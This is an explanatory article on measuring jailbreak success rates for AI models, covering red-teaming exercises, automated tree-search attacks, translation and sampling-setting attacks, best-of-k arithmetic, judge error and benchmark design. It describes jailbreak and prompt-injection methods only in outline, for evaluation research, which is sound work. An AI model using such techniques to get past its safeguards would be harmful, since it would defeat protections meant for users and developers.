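# Jailbreak success rates and the attackers who produce them

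## What a jailbreak success rate counts

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. A chatbot will normally refuse a plain request for help building a weapon, but someone who rewords the request, puts it in a story or keeps pressing over several turns may get the help anyway. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In the usual kind of prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for the user.

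A jailbreak success rate is the share of harmful requests that a group of attackers got a model to fulfil. Companies and researchers use such rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. But the rate depends on the model and also on the people or programs attacking it, including the skill, time and pay they had. How much of the rate is due to the model and how much to the attackers is disputed.

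### The attackers

Jailbreak success rates come from red-teaming, which NIST describes as structured, often adversarial testing to find flaws in an AI system. A red-teamer may be a person or a program. The target is the model and any filters around it.

Red-teaming exercises with human workers can be loosely organised. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Anthropic ran on its early models. The company recruited 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. It asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a few example topics, but let them choose the harm. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of getting a bad answer. After each conversation, typically one to four turns long,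 workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Because they had no fixed list of harmful requests, the exercise produced average scores rather than a percentage of requests fulfilled.

Automated red-teaming uses a program to search for jailbreaks. In a common design, one language model writes a prompt and repeatedly revises it based on the target's replies, until a scoring model registers a success or the budget runs out. Other programs search using direct access to the target's internals. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), these searches find unnatural but effective inputs that human testers often miss.

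### From attempts to a percentage

To calculate a success rate, testers need a list of attack goals (each a single harmful request), one or more attempts at each goal, a judge to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and a rule for combining the results. The judge can be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another model.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The goals were 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and child safety. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attack prompts. In the most successful kind of attack, it built a tree of candidate prompts for each goal and dropped the weak branches, while a fast scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five models from five vendors then judged every flagged reply, and Franco counted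 a jailbreak only if at least four of them rated the reply harmful. The tree search produced jailbreaks for 667 of the 7,826 goals (8.5%) against Opus 4.8 and 393 (5.0%) against Fable 5.

A jailbreak success rate depends heavily on the judge. Of the 6,840 replies that went to the panel, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0%. A tester using only the OpenAI model would have reported more than three times as many jailbreaks as one using only the Google model.

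Crude judges can do much worse than that. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate the request into a less widely used language. The success rate was 96.0% when a rule counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked for specific and convincing answers. The researchers read 50 replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Researchers have no agreed definition of success to settle such cases. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a study may require only that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt at an answer, or that the answer served the harmful purpose.

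### Goals achieved, not attempts that worked

Researchers' usual term, "attack success rate" (ASR), suggests a share of attacks, but most published rates are a share of goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term misleading for that reason in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Often a goal counts as achieved if any one of the attempts at it worked.

The gap between the two can be very large. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. With one try per request, the stricter judge found no successes. With 100 tries per request, it counted 25 of the 50 requests as successful, a rate of 50% (the researchers' own informal reading of the replies gave about 42%). A request counted as successful if just one of its 100 replies was harmful, so the 50% could mean as few as 25 harmful replies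 out of 5,000, or 0.5%.

One exception is the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, which counts replies. Across its eight target models, 11.08% of replies to plain harmful requests broke its safety standard, compared with 18.65% of replies to jailbreak prompts. Another exception is Franco, who counts attempts. An "attempt" there can mean either a complete tree search for one goal, which includes many prompts, or a single prompt in a fixed disguise, so a reader has to check what the word covers before comparing two rates.

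The rule that one success in k attempts is enough gives the best-of-k rate, also written ASR@k. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of working and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is 63%. The increase from 1% to 63% comes only from making more attempts, with the same model and the same attack.

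The formula can overshoot badly because p differs between real goals. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model. The figures are for prompt injection, but the arithmetic is the same. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With p at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. This is probably because attackers achieved some goals early and used the remaining attempts on harder ones.

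### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are awkward for comparing the effects of attackers and models because they can't go below 0 or above 100. An attacker who adds 30 points to a rate of 50% cannot add 30 points to a rate of 90%. Statisticians often use the odds instead, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A rate of 2% has odds of 1/49 and log-odds of about −3.9.

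Suppose a better attacker multiplies the odds of success by four, which adds about 1.4 to the log-odds. This raises the success rate from 50% to 80% against one model, but only from 2% to 7.5% against another. The improvement in percentage points is more than five times as large on the first model as on the second, though the improvement in log-odds is identical. On the log-odds scale, a researcher can write a result as the sum of one term for the model and one for the attacker.

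Real data may not fit such a sum. Changing the attacker may raise the success rate a lot against one model and hardly at all against another. This is an attacker-by-model interaction, and if it is large enough, the models' ranking depends on who attacks them.

### What enters a rate besides the model

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 exercises with human red-teamers and 190 works on automated methods. They found thirteen dimensions along which instructions and their settings vary. Several of these bear directly on the rate:

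- The attackers' skill. Some exercises state no requirement at all, while others recruit licensed professionals or security practitioners. Tools matter too. On one platform with 30 security challenges for language models, according to *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, though, and they may have been the more skilled ones to begin with.
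- The budget, meaning the limit on attempts, time, money or computation. Engagements run from thirty minutes to two weeks. With enough time the rate can stop telling models apart altogether: Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, reports that testers broke every system they tried, although the time they needed rose for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.
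- The instructions. These range from a single line to several hundred words, with or without worked examples and a definition of harm.
- The incentives, which for people include fixed pay, prize money and appeals to help make AI safer. A program may have a reward signal instead.
- The judge. In some exercises red-teamers flag their own successes afterwards; in others a numerical score feeds back into the attack while it is still running.

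Even a full description of the recruits may not describe the people who produced most of the attacks. In the Anthropic exercise, Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so an average over attacks mostly reflects those 50 people. Automated studies have a similar problem. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one attacker model and, some months later, attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer one, because the old attacker was no longer the strongest available. Franco notes that the difference between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 results therefore reflects both the target and the attacker.

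### Two models and two kinds of attacker

In an invented example, two companies each test a model with a mixed group of novices and experts, who make one attempt at each goal. Both companies use the same goals and the same flawless judge.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of novices | 2% | 1% |
| Success rate of experts | 50% | 40% |
| Share of attempts by novices | 80% | 20% |
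| Share of attempts by experts | 20% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 11.6% | 32.2% |

A model can be harder to jailbreak for both novices and experts and still have a higher overall success rate, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on each of two models, A and B. Against A, novices succeed in 16 of 800 attempts (2%) and experts in 100 of 200 (50%), for an overall rate of 11.6%. Against B, novices succeed in 2 of 200 attempts (1%) and experts in 320 of 800 (40%), for an overall rate of 32.2%. Anyone who saw only the overall rates would conclude that B is nearly three times as easy to break, when its rate is higher because experts made 80% of the attempts on B and only 20% of those on A.

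Both novices and experts find B the harder target, though its advantage on the log-odds scale is about 0.7 against novices and 0.4 against experts. This attacker-by-model interaction doesn't change the models' ranking within either group. B has the higher overall jailbreak success rate only because its company hired more experts and so tested it more severely.

A single exercise can guard against this by assigning red-teamers to models at random, as Anthropic did in 2022 without telling workers which model they had. Two companies that recruit separately don't have this protection, but anyone who knows each group's success rate can reweight both models' results to a common mix of testers. Published rates seldom include that breakdown. Both figures in the example are correct counts of what each set of testers achieved, so more careful counting would not have removed the problem.

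### Three views of the number

One view is that a rate mainly measures the model, because changing the attackers tends to raise or lower all models' rates together without changing their order. Another is that a rate measures the attackers and the model together, and that interpreting it requires first naming the attackers and goals it represents (its estimand, in statistical terms). A third approach is to study something other than the average attacker's success, either whether the strongest attacker gets through, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) do in *The Attacker Moves Second*, or how much time and effort the break took, as Davies does.

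Much of the disagreement is over factual questions, such as how widely red-teamers differ in skill, how much their instructions and pay change what they find, whether more tries or another kind of attack would change how the models rank, and whether stronger automated attackers widen or close the gaps between models. Some of it is about purpose, because a company that wants to know what its ordinary users will manage to do needs a different number from one that fears a single determined expert.

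## The view that a rate mainly measures the model

On this view, a jailbreak success rate measures the model, much as a crash test measures the car. If testers use the same attackers (people or programs), goals, budget and judge on two models, any difference between the success rates must come from the models or from chance. Stronger attackers would raise the rates, but they would raise them for every model, so the comparison would not be affected.

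Governments and companies often report results as if they mainly measured the model. NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. A gap that large under a single technique is hard to explain except by differences between the models. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, wrote in 2026 that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 appeared "potentially more robust" to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader would take both statements to hold regardless of who is attacking.

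To hold the attackers fixed, researchers either run one set of attacks against every model or have the same people attack several models.

### One set of attacks for every model

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark suite for automated attacks. It found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on such attacks. The maximum reply length, which nobody had standardised, could alone change the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench standardised that length, the judge and a list of 510 harmful requests. The judge counted a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if its code didn't work, so that a weak model would not look safe merely because it was incompetent.

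Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods across 33 models. Success rates were similar within a family of models from one developer and very different between families. Within families, size made no difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters, although larger models had seemed harder to attack in Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study. The researchers concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. This clustering is good evidence that a rate mainly measures the model, because there would be no reason for rates to cluster by developer if they mostly reflected the attackers. But every model was weak against at least one attack, and every attack did badly against at least one model, so a model's average rate depends on which attacks are tested.

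Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakBench* with a shared judge and 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much. They deliberately did not standardise the attacks, because they expected a good attacker to adapt to each defence. Prompts written against an undefended model and reused on a defended one give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

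This exposes a weakness in the crash-test comparison. Unlike a person, who tries something else after a refusal, a stored prompt stays the same and may happen to suit one model better than another. In the MLCommons benchmark, for example, Maple and colleagues chose their attack settings by trying them on three open-weight models, one of which, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight they then tested. They discovered the overlap only after running the tests, and note that it may have made Qwen look weaker than it is.

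The judge is also hard to hold fixed, and changing it can reorder the results. The translation attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested ranked first of eight under the refusal-phrase rule and last under the stricter judge. Even using the same judge doesn't guarantee that models are treated equally. On replies that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of the harmful ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. In the benchmark, it rated fewer than a fifth of the replies to jailbreak prompts harmful, so its false-alarm rate must have been much lower there. The error rate may also differ between models, as Maple and colleagues warn, since it varies so much between sets of replies.

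### The same people on several models

Testers can assign human attackers to models at random. Each model then faces, on average, the same mix of skill, patience and imagination, including traits that nobody measured. Alternatively, each person can attack several models in balanced numbers, which lets testers compare each person's results across models. This design needs fewer people, but a trick learned on one model may help on the next, so testers have to vary the order or the tasks.

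In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) had the same pool of people attack three systems at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether they could train a model to put its developer's instructions above conflicting ones from a user. The attack goals were harmless, such as making the model reveal a secret PIN, say a banned word or abandon a required format. A short program could check for most of these violations, which avoids much of the trouble with judges. The three systems were GPT-5-Mini; a retrained version called GPT-5-Mini-R; and GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor, in which the same model also checked each reply for violations. If the monitor found a violation, the attack counted as a failure.

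The attackers were 127 remote workers across the United States, with qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to PhDs. Each worker received ten assignments, each pairing one of the three systems with one of 19 types of task. No worker got the same type of task twice, so nobody could solve a task on one system and reuse the solution on another.

On top of base pay, the researchers offered a bounty for each pairing of system and task type. The bounty was $30 for every worker assigned to the pairing, split among those who succeeded. Most pairings had 17 workers, so a sole winner would get $510, while 17 winners would get $30 each. The researchers wanted people to try hard on difficult tasks and to keep their solutions to themselves, since shared solutions would make individual workers look more able than they were.

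| | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R | GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| Success rate | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Average attempts per task | 32.8 | 52.4 | 43.1 |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Retraining cut the workers' success rate from 36.2% to 11.7%, a fall far too large to be chance. Their odds of success dropped to less than a quarter of what they had been, a change of about 1.45 in log-odds. The monitor's effect is less certain. Workers beat the monitored system in about 19 of 268 tasks and the unmonitored one in about 31 of 265, a difference that chance could explain.

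Guo and colleagues do not say whether they assigned workers at random. They also do not explain why they report only 804 tasks, when 127 workers with ten assignments each would make 1,270. If workers abandoned hopeless tasks and those tasks went unrecorded, the true success rates would be lower than reported, probably most of all for the hardened systems. However, the three systems ended up with almost equal numbers of tasks, which makes a large distortion of this kind less likely.

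### Effort that depends on the target

Even here, the attackers behaved differently from model to model, making an average of 33 attempts per task on GPT-5-Mini, 52 on the retrained model and 43 on the monitored one. Some of the difference probably arises because attackers have little reason to continue once they succeed, so they finish sooner on easy targets. Guo and colleagues also read it as a sign that attackers put more effort into the harder systems.

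The bounty gave workers more reason to try to break the retrained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, because a success against it was worth about three times as much as one against GPT-5-Mini. The payment rule was the same for every system. At the average success rates, about six of 17 workers would succeed against GPT-5-Mini and receive about $83 each, while two would succeed against GPT-5-Mini-R and receive about $255 each.

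In this experiment, workers jailbroke GPT-5-Mini-R less often even though they tried more times, so the gap would probably have been wider with equal effort. Other pay schemes could bias the result the opposite way. People paid a flat fee may give up early on a model that is hard to jailbreak, making it look safer than it would if they tried equally hard on every model. Testers can prevent this by requiring a set number of attempts per goal, but the rate then applies to that number of attempts and not to people who decide for themselves when to stop.

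### From a comparison to a number

The experiment shows that these workers, with these tasks and this bounty, broke GPT-5-Mini-R much less often than GPT-5-Mini, but it doesn't establish 11.7% as a property of GPT-5-Mini-R. Guo and colleagues also attacked GPT-5-Mini-R with a language model whose safety training they had removed, and they trained this attacker by rewarding each success. The attacker's success rate started low and rose during training, while the target stayed the same.

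A defender of the view can reply that only the difference between models was supposed to carry over to other attackers, not the rate itself. Suppose that retraining lowers every attacker's log-odds of success by 1.45. Experts who break GPT-5-Mini 80% of the time would then break GPT-5-Mini-R 48% of the time, and novices who succeed 5% of the time would drop to 1.2%. None of these percentages is close to 11.7%, but the effect of retraining is the same for every attacker and would be a real property of the two models. This reply depends on the assumption that the effect is constant, which overall rates for one group of workers can't test.

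### Fixed attacks age

Another problem with a fixed suite is that developers can train against it. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 published attacks against ten models. One attack, which varies a stock of ready-made prompts, succeeded on 92.5% of goals against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another, which disguises the request as a different task, fell only from 83% to 79.5%. Developers would therefore seem to have nearly solved the problem or hardly started on it, depending on which attack the suite was built around.

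Xu and colleagues also tested directly whether exposure to a benchmark lowers success rates. They trained two older models on HarmBench, and the rates fell by an average of 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on newly written goals. The models had evidently learned more than a list of forbidden requests. However, the researchers used the same 13 attack methods on both sets of goals, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would resist an unfamiliar one. A result in the HarmBench paper suggests they might resist it less well. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against one search attack and got its success rate down to 5.9%, compared with 30.2% for the next best model, but their model ranked only third when success rates were averaged over a wider set of attacks.

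Exposure to the benchmark explains only part of the gap between older and newer models. After training on HarmBench, the older models still had an average attack success rate of 32.1% on it, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to better safety training, which fits the view that the rate mainly measures the model.

Developers' own tests age in the same way. In the IH-Challenge work, retraining raised the share of attacks resisted on a fixed internal set of prompt injections from 44% to 100%. That set can no longer register improvement, although people could still break the same model on other tasks. OpenAI reported in its documentation for GPT-5 that its standard set of disallowed requests "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes. These were requests for banned content, not jailbreaks, but the problem is the same. The company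 moved to harder conversations built around cases that its existing models handled badly. A test made from one company's failures makes sense for tracking that company's progress, but it is not a neutral way to compare the company with others.

In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer harmful replies to known jailbreaks than to the same requests put plainly. They may have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse it. They may also have failed to understand the disguised request, or the judge may have misread their replies, and Maple and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. Only the first involves safety training, and learning to recognise known styles might not help against a jailbreak in a new one.

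MLCommons keeps its choice of attacks secret so that developers can't tune their models to it. This probably helps less than it seems, because all the attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, which developers can read too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks in general, found that age was the factor most consistently linked to a benchmark no longer separating models, and that keeping test sets private didn't reliably prevent this. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) raises the possibility that models score higher just from learning a benchmark's format, without having seen its questions.

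Replacing the attacks in a test suite keeps it useful, but the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Jailbreaks raised the share of harmful replies by 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark and by 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions.

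### What the view needs across studies

Two companies' published rates usually come from different sets of attacks and different groups of people. For the view to hold in such comparisons, changing the attackers must not change the order of the models. If model A has a lower success rate than model B against crowdworkers, it must also have a lower one against security professionals and automated attackers, given the same goals, budget and judge. This is a weaker requirement than a constant difference in log-odds, because the size of the gap between A and B may vary with the kind of attacker.

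Even if models keep the same order for every kind of attacker, published rates can rank two of them wrongly when one faced more experts, as in the earlier example of novices and experts. To test whether the order stays the same, researchers need studies in which at least two kinds of attacker try to jailbreak the same several models. The order is most likely to hold when the models' rates are far apart, as with NIST's 94% and 8%. When the rates are a few points apart, a slight advantage for one kind of attacker against one model could reverse the order.

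## The view that a rate measures attackers and model together

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a jailbreak success rate as an estimate of the chance that a certain kind of attacker, pursuing certain goals under certain conditions, gets a certain model to do something harmful. If two studies differ in their attackers, goals or conditions, their rates estimate different quantities, and the model with the higher rate is not necessarily less safe.

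### What a rate estimates

The argument starts from clinical trials. Suppose researchers assign patients at random to a new treatment or the standard one, and three years later 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. These figures are indisputable as a description of those patients. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment also assumes that patients outside the trial would live longer on it, which is an inference from a sample to a population. The doctor further assumes that three-year survival is a good measure of which treatment is better, although side effects and cost may matter too. The share of all such patients who would survive three years if given the new treatment is the estimand, and the 65% is an estimate of it.

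The drug industry has widely adopted a framework that defines an estimand, the quantity a study aims to estimate, by five components, including the population, the treatments, the endpoint and the summary measure (Drury et al., 2025, *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*). Chouldechova and colleagues complain that jailbreak researchers often go straight from a loose idea such as "safety" to a list of requests, a judge and a table of rates.

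To fill the gap they propose a probabilistic threat model. In computer security, a threat model sets out where a system is open to attack and what counts as a successful one. Theirs has three parts:

- Success criteria, which state exactly what kinds of reply count as undesirable. An ideal referee would apply them without error. The judge in a real study is an imperfect substitute for that referee.
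- A distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests that matter and how often each comes up. A benchmark's list of requests is a sample from it, good or bad.
- The conditions of attack, which cover the attackers' constraints, resources and information. Skill, time and tools would belong here.

Once these three parts and the number of tries per goal are fixed, the estimand is the probability that the attackers achieve a goal drawn from the distribution. Kaur (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A harm rate depends on the model, the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

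### Two requirements

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of rates is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own estimand well. A trial with the right endpoint would fail this requirement if its staff misrecorded deaths more often in one group than in the other.

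A significance test checks neither requirement, because it deals only with chance. Chance is also a problem. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 requests per model for an 80% probability of detecting a fall in the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, but AdvBench, one of the most widely used lists, has only 520 requests.

Running the same test on two models doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, since a developer may have trained one of them on that test. A valid comparison also doesn't always require identical tests. For example, to compare how much toxic speech a system produces in English and in French, researchers need one definition of toxic speech but two sets of prompts.

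Kaur gives an example of a published rate that is easy to misread. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a reply more harmful than a standard refusal in four of 328 test cases, or 1.2%. But the company had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. A claim about how often users will receive harmful replies requires the rate per reply, which could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

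### 0.89 against 0.31

In the paper's main case, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) compared two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method varied the settings that control how the model picks its next word. The older method searched for a string of characters to add to the request. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

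The two methods got different numbers of chances. The researchers sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings for the new method, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising reply for the judge. For the old method, they ran the search for 500 steps and then sampled a single reply. The 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single reply does. By the best-of-k formula, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have let the older method submit 392 of the 500 strings it found during the search.

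They then checked whether the settings mattered by sampling 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). But the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that under one setting 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, while under another every request succeeds one time in five. A single try succeeds 20% of the time under both. With 49 tries per request, the rate is still 20% under the first setting but nearly 100% under the second. The real data showed a less extreme version of this pattern. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of those that had no chance gained a small one, and a small chance on each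 try adds up to a large chance over 49 tries.

It is unclear how much elaborate jailbreaks add to simply repeating a request. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request, with a baseline that sent the unaltered request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the baseline success rate was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the rate rose to 0.83. The best of the 17 methods scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

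The 0.83 is probably too high, though. Chouldechova and colleagues judged replies with a classifier that Huang and colleagues had released. Chu's judge was different, so they don't compare the two figures directly. When Nguyen and colleagues gave each unaltered request 100 tries, the same classifier rated 80% of the requests as successful, compared with 50% for the stricter judge. Some of the replies behind the high scores were incoherent text containing words from the request, which tends to be more common at higher temperatures. The objection to comparing 392 tries with one doesn't depend on the 0.83, and both groups of researchers conclude that the unaltered request should get as many tries as the jailbreak.

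### Requests that are not harmful

A rate can also mislead when the requests poorly represent the harms that matter. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. In some categories, such as adult content, 80% to 94% of the unaltered requests succeeded on the first try on some models. Either those models were very unsafe or the requests were not really forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found some that asked, for example, about using adult dating apps and how adult websites charge their subscribers.

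They compared each of the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. A helpful answer would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something forbidden rather than asking it to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses.

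The choice of requests also undermines claims that a model is weaker on one kind of harm than another. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of requests across categories, so a higher rate for hate speech than for fraud may only mean that the hate speech requests were easier.

### The judge as a rival explanation

When two studies report different rates, it is tempting to credit the difference to the models or to the attackers. The judge is a third candidate. Its errors come in two kinds, which its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) describe. The TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal,

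expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe models can get quite different rates from the same judge. In their example attackers succeed half the time against both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The error rates in this table reproduce their result:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
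| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

For model A the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for model B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge misses more real successes against A and counts more failed attempts as successes against B. A researcher who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would find 80% for both models and would not notice this difference.

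If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both models, and its TPR were higher than its FPR, its errors would shrink the expected gap between the models' rates but not change their order. For example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% turns a true difference of 10 points into an expected difference of 6. Its errors would make equal models look different, or reverse the order of unequal ones, only if its error rates differed between the models.

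The formula also limits how much of a gap between models the judge's errors can explain. False alarms push the rate up and misses push it down, so the expected rate can't differ from the true one by more than the share of replies the judge gets wrong. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two equally safe models can create a gap of at most 40 points. NIST reported a gap of 86 points between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and US models. With one judged reply per request, a judge would have to get at least 43% of replies wrong, averaged over the two sides, to produce that gap between equally safe models. But an average error of 2.5% could produce a gap of five points.

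Judges do make more errors on some models than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who developed a set of jailbreaks, noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that their judges often misclassified as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same paper, the choice of judge changed which of two models had the higher success rate. With a rule-based judge, the rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with a judge built on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

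Judge error may also explain why success rates fell with longer replies, the finding that led the HarmBench team to fix the reply length. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful reply harmless, unless the model takes back what it said. They think it plausible that the judge makes different errors on longer replies. Fixing the length makes the test uniform but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

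A judge's false alarms inflate the success rate more when each goal gets more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of failed replies, independently, would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if no reply was harmful. A judge that seems excellent on single replies can therefore be useless for measuring a best-of-50 rate.

Researchers can correct for known errors by solving the formula for the true rate:

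true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The estimator works only if the judge does better than guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) expresses as TPR > FPR. In the example above, the corrected rates are (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for model B, both equal to 50%.

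The error rates are hard to get. Researchers have to estimate them from replies that people have labelled, and they need such labels for every model and every kind of attack, because the errors differ. Using error rates from another set of replies can give impossible results. For example, correcting the MLCommons benchmark's 18.65% rate for jailbreak prompts with its judge's error rates on human-labelled replies gives about minus 42%.

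### What 76 papers count as success

All this assumes that the judge's question has a right answer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined how harm was defined in 76 red-teaming papers found through a June 2025 search. Of these papers, 66 reported a success rate. Only five developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the judging model (a few papers did more than one of these things). In most of the papers, then, the success criteria came with a borrowed dataset, classifier or judge prompt.

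Wan and colleagues then tested what difference the borrowed judges make. They ran two attacks on two small Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. They gave all 2,080 replies to each of eight judges from the literature, which were a list of refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four prompts for GPT-4o. One author also labelled the 1,040 replies to the weaker attack, which searches for strings of characters to add to the request.

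By the human labels, this attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3, a difference well within chance. Six of the eight judges also put the two models within one point of each other. The other two disagreed about which model was weaker:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

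The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3 that the human had found, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool, which was given the reply without the request, flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human did not count as successes. Of these, 32 appear to be refusals, mostly ones that mentioned the bombs or weapons the user had asked about. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference between the models remains statistically significant only with the moderation tool as judge, but a paper that relied on either judge alone might well have reported that one model was safer.

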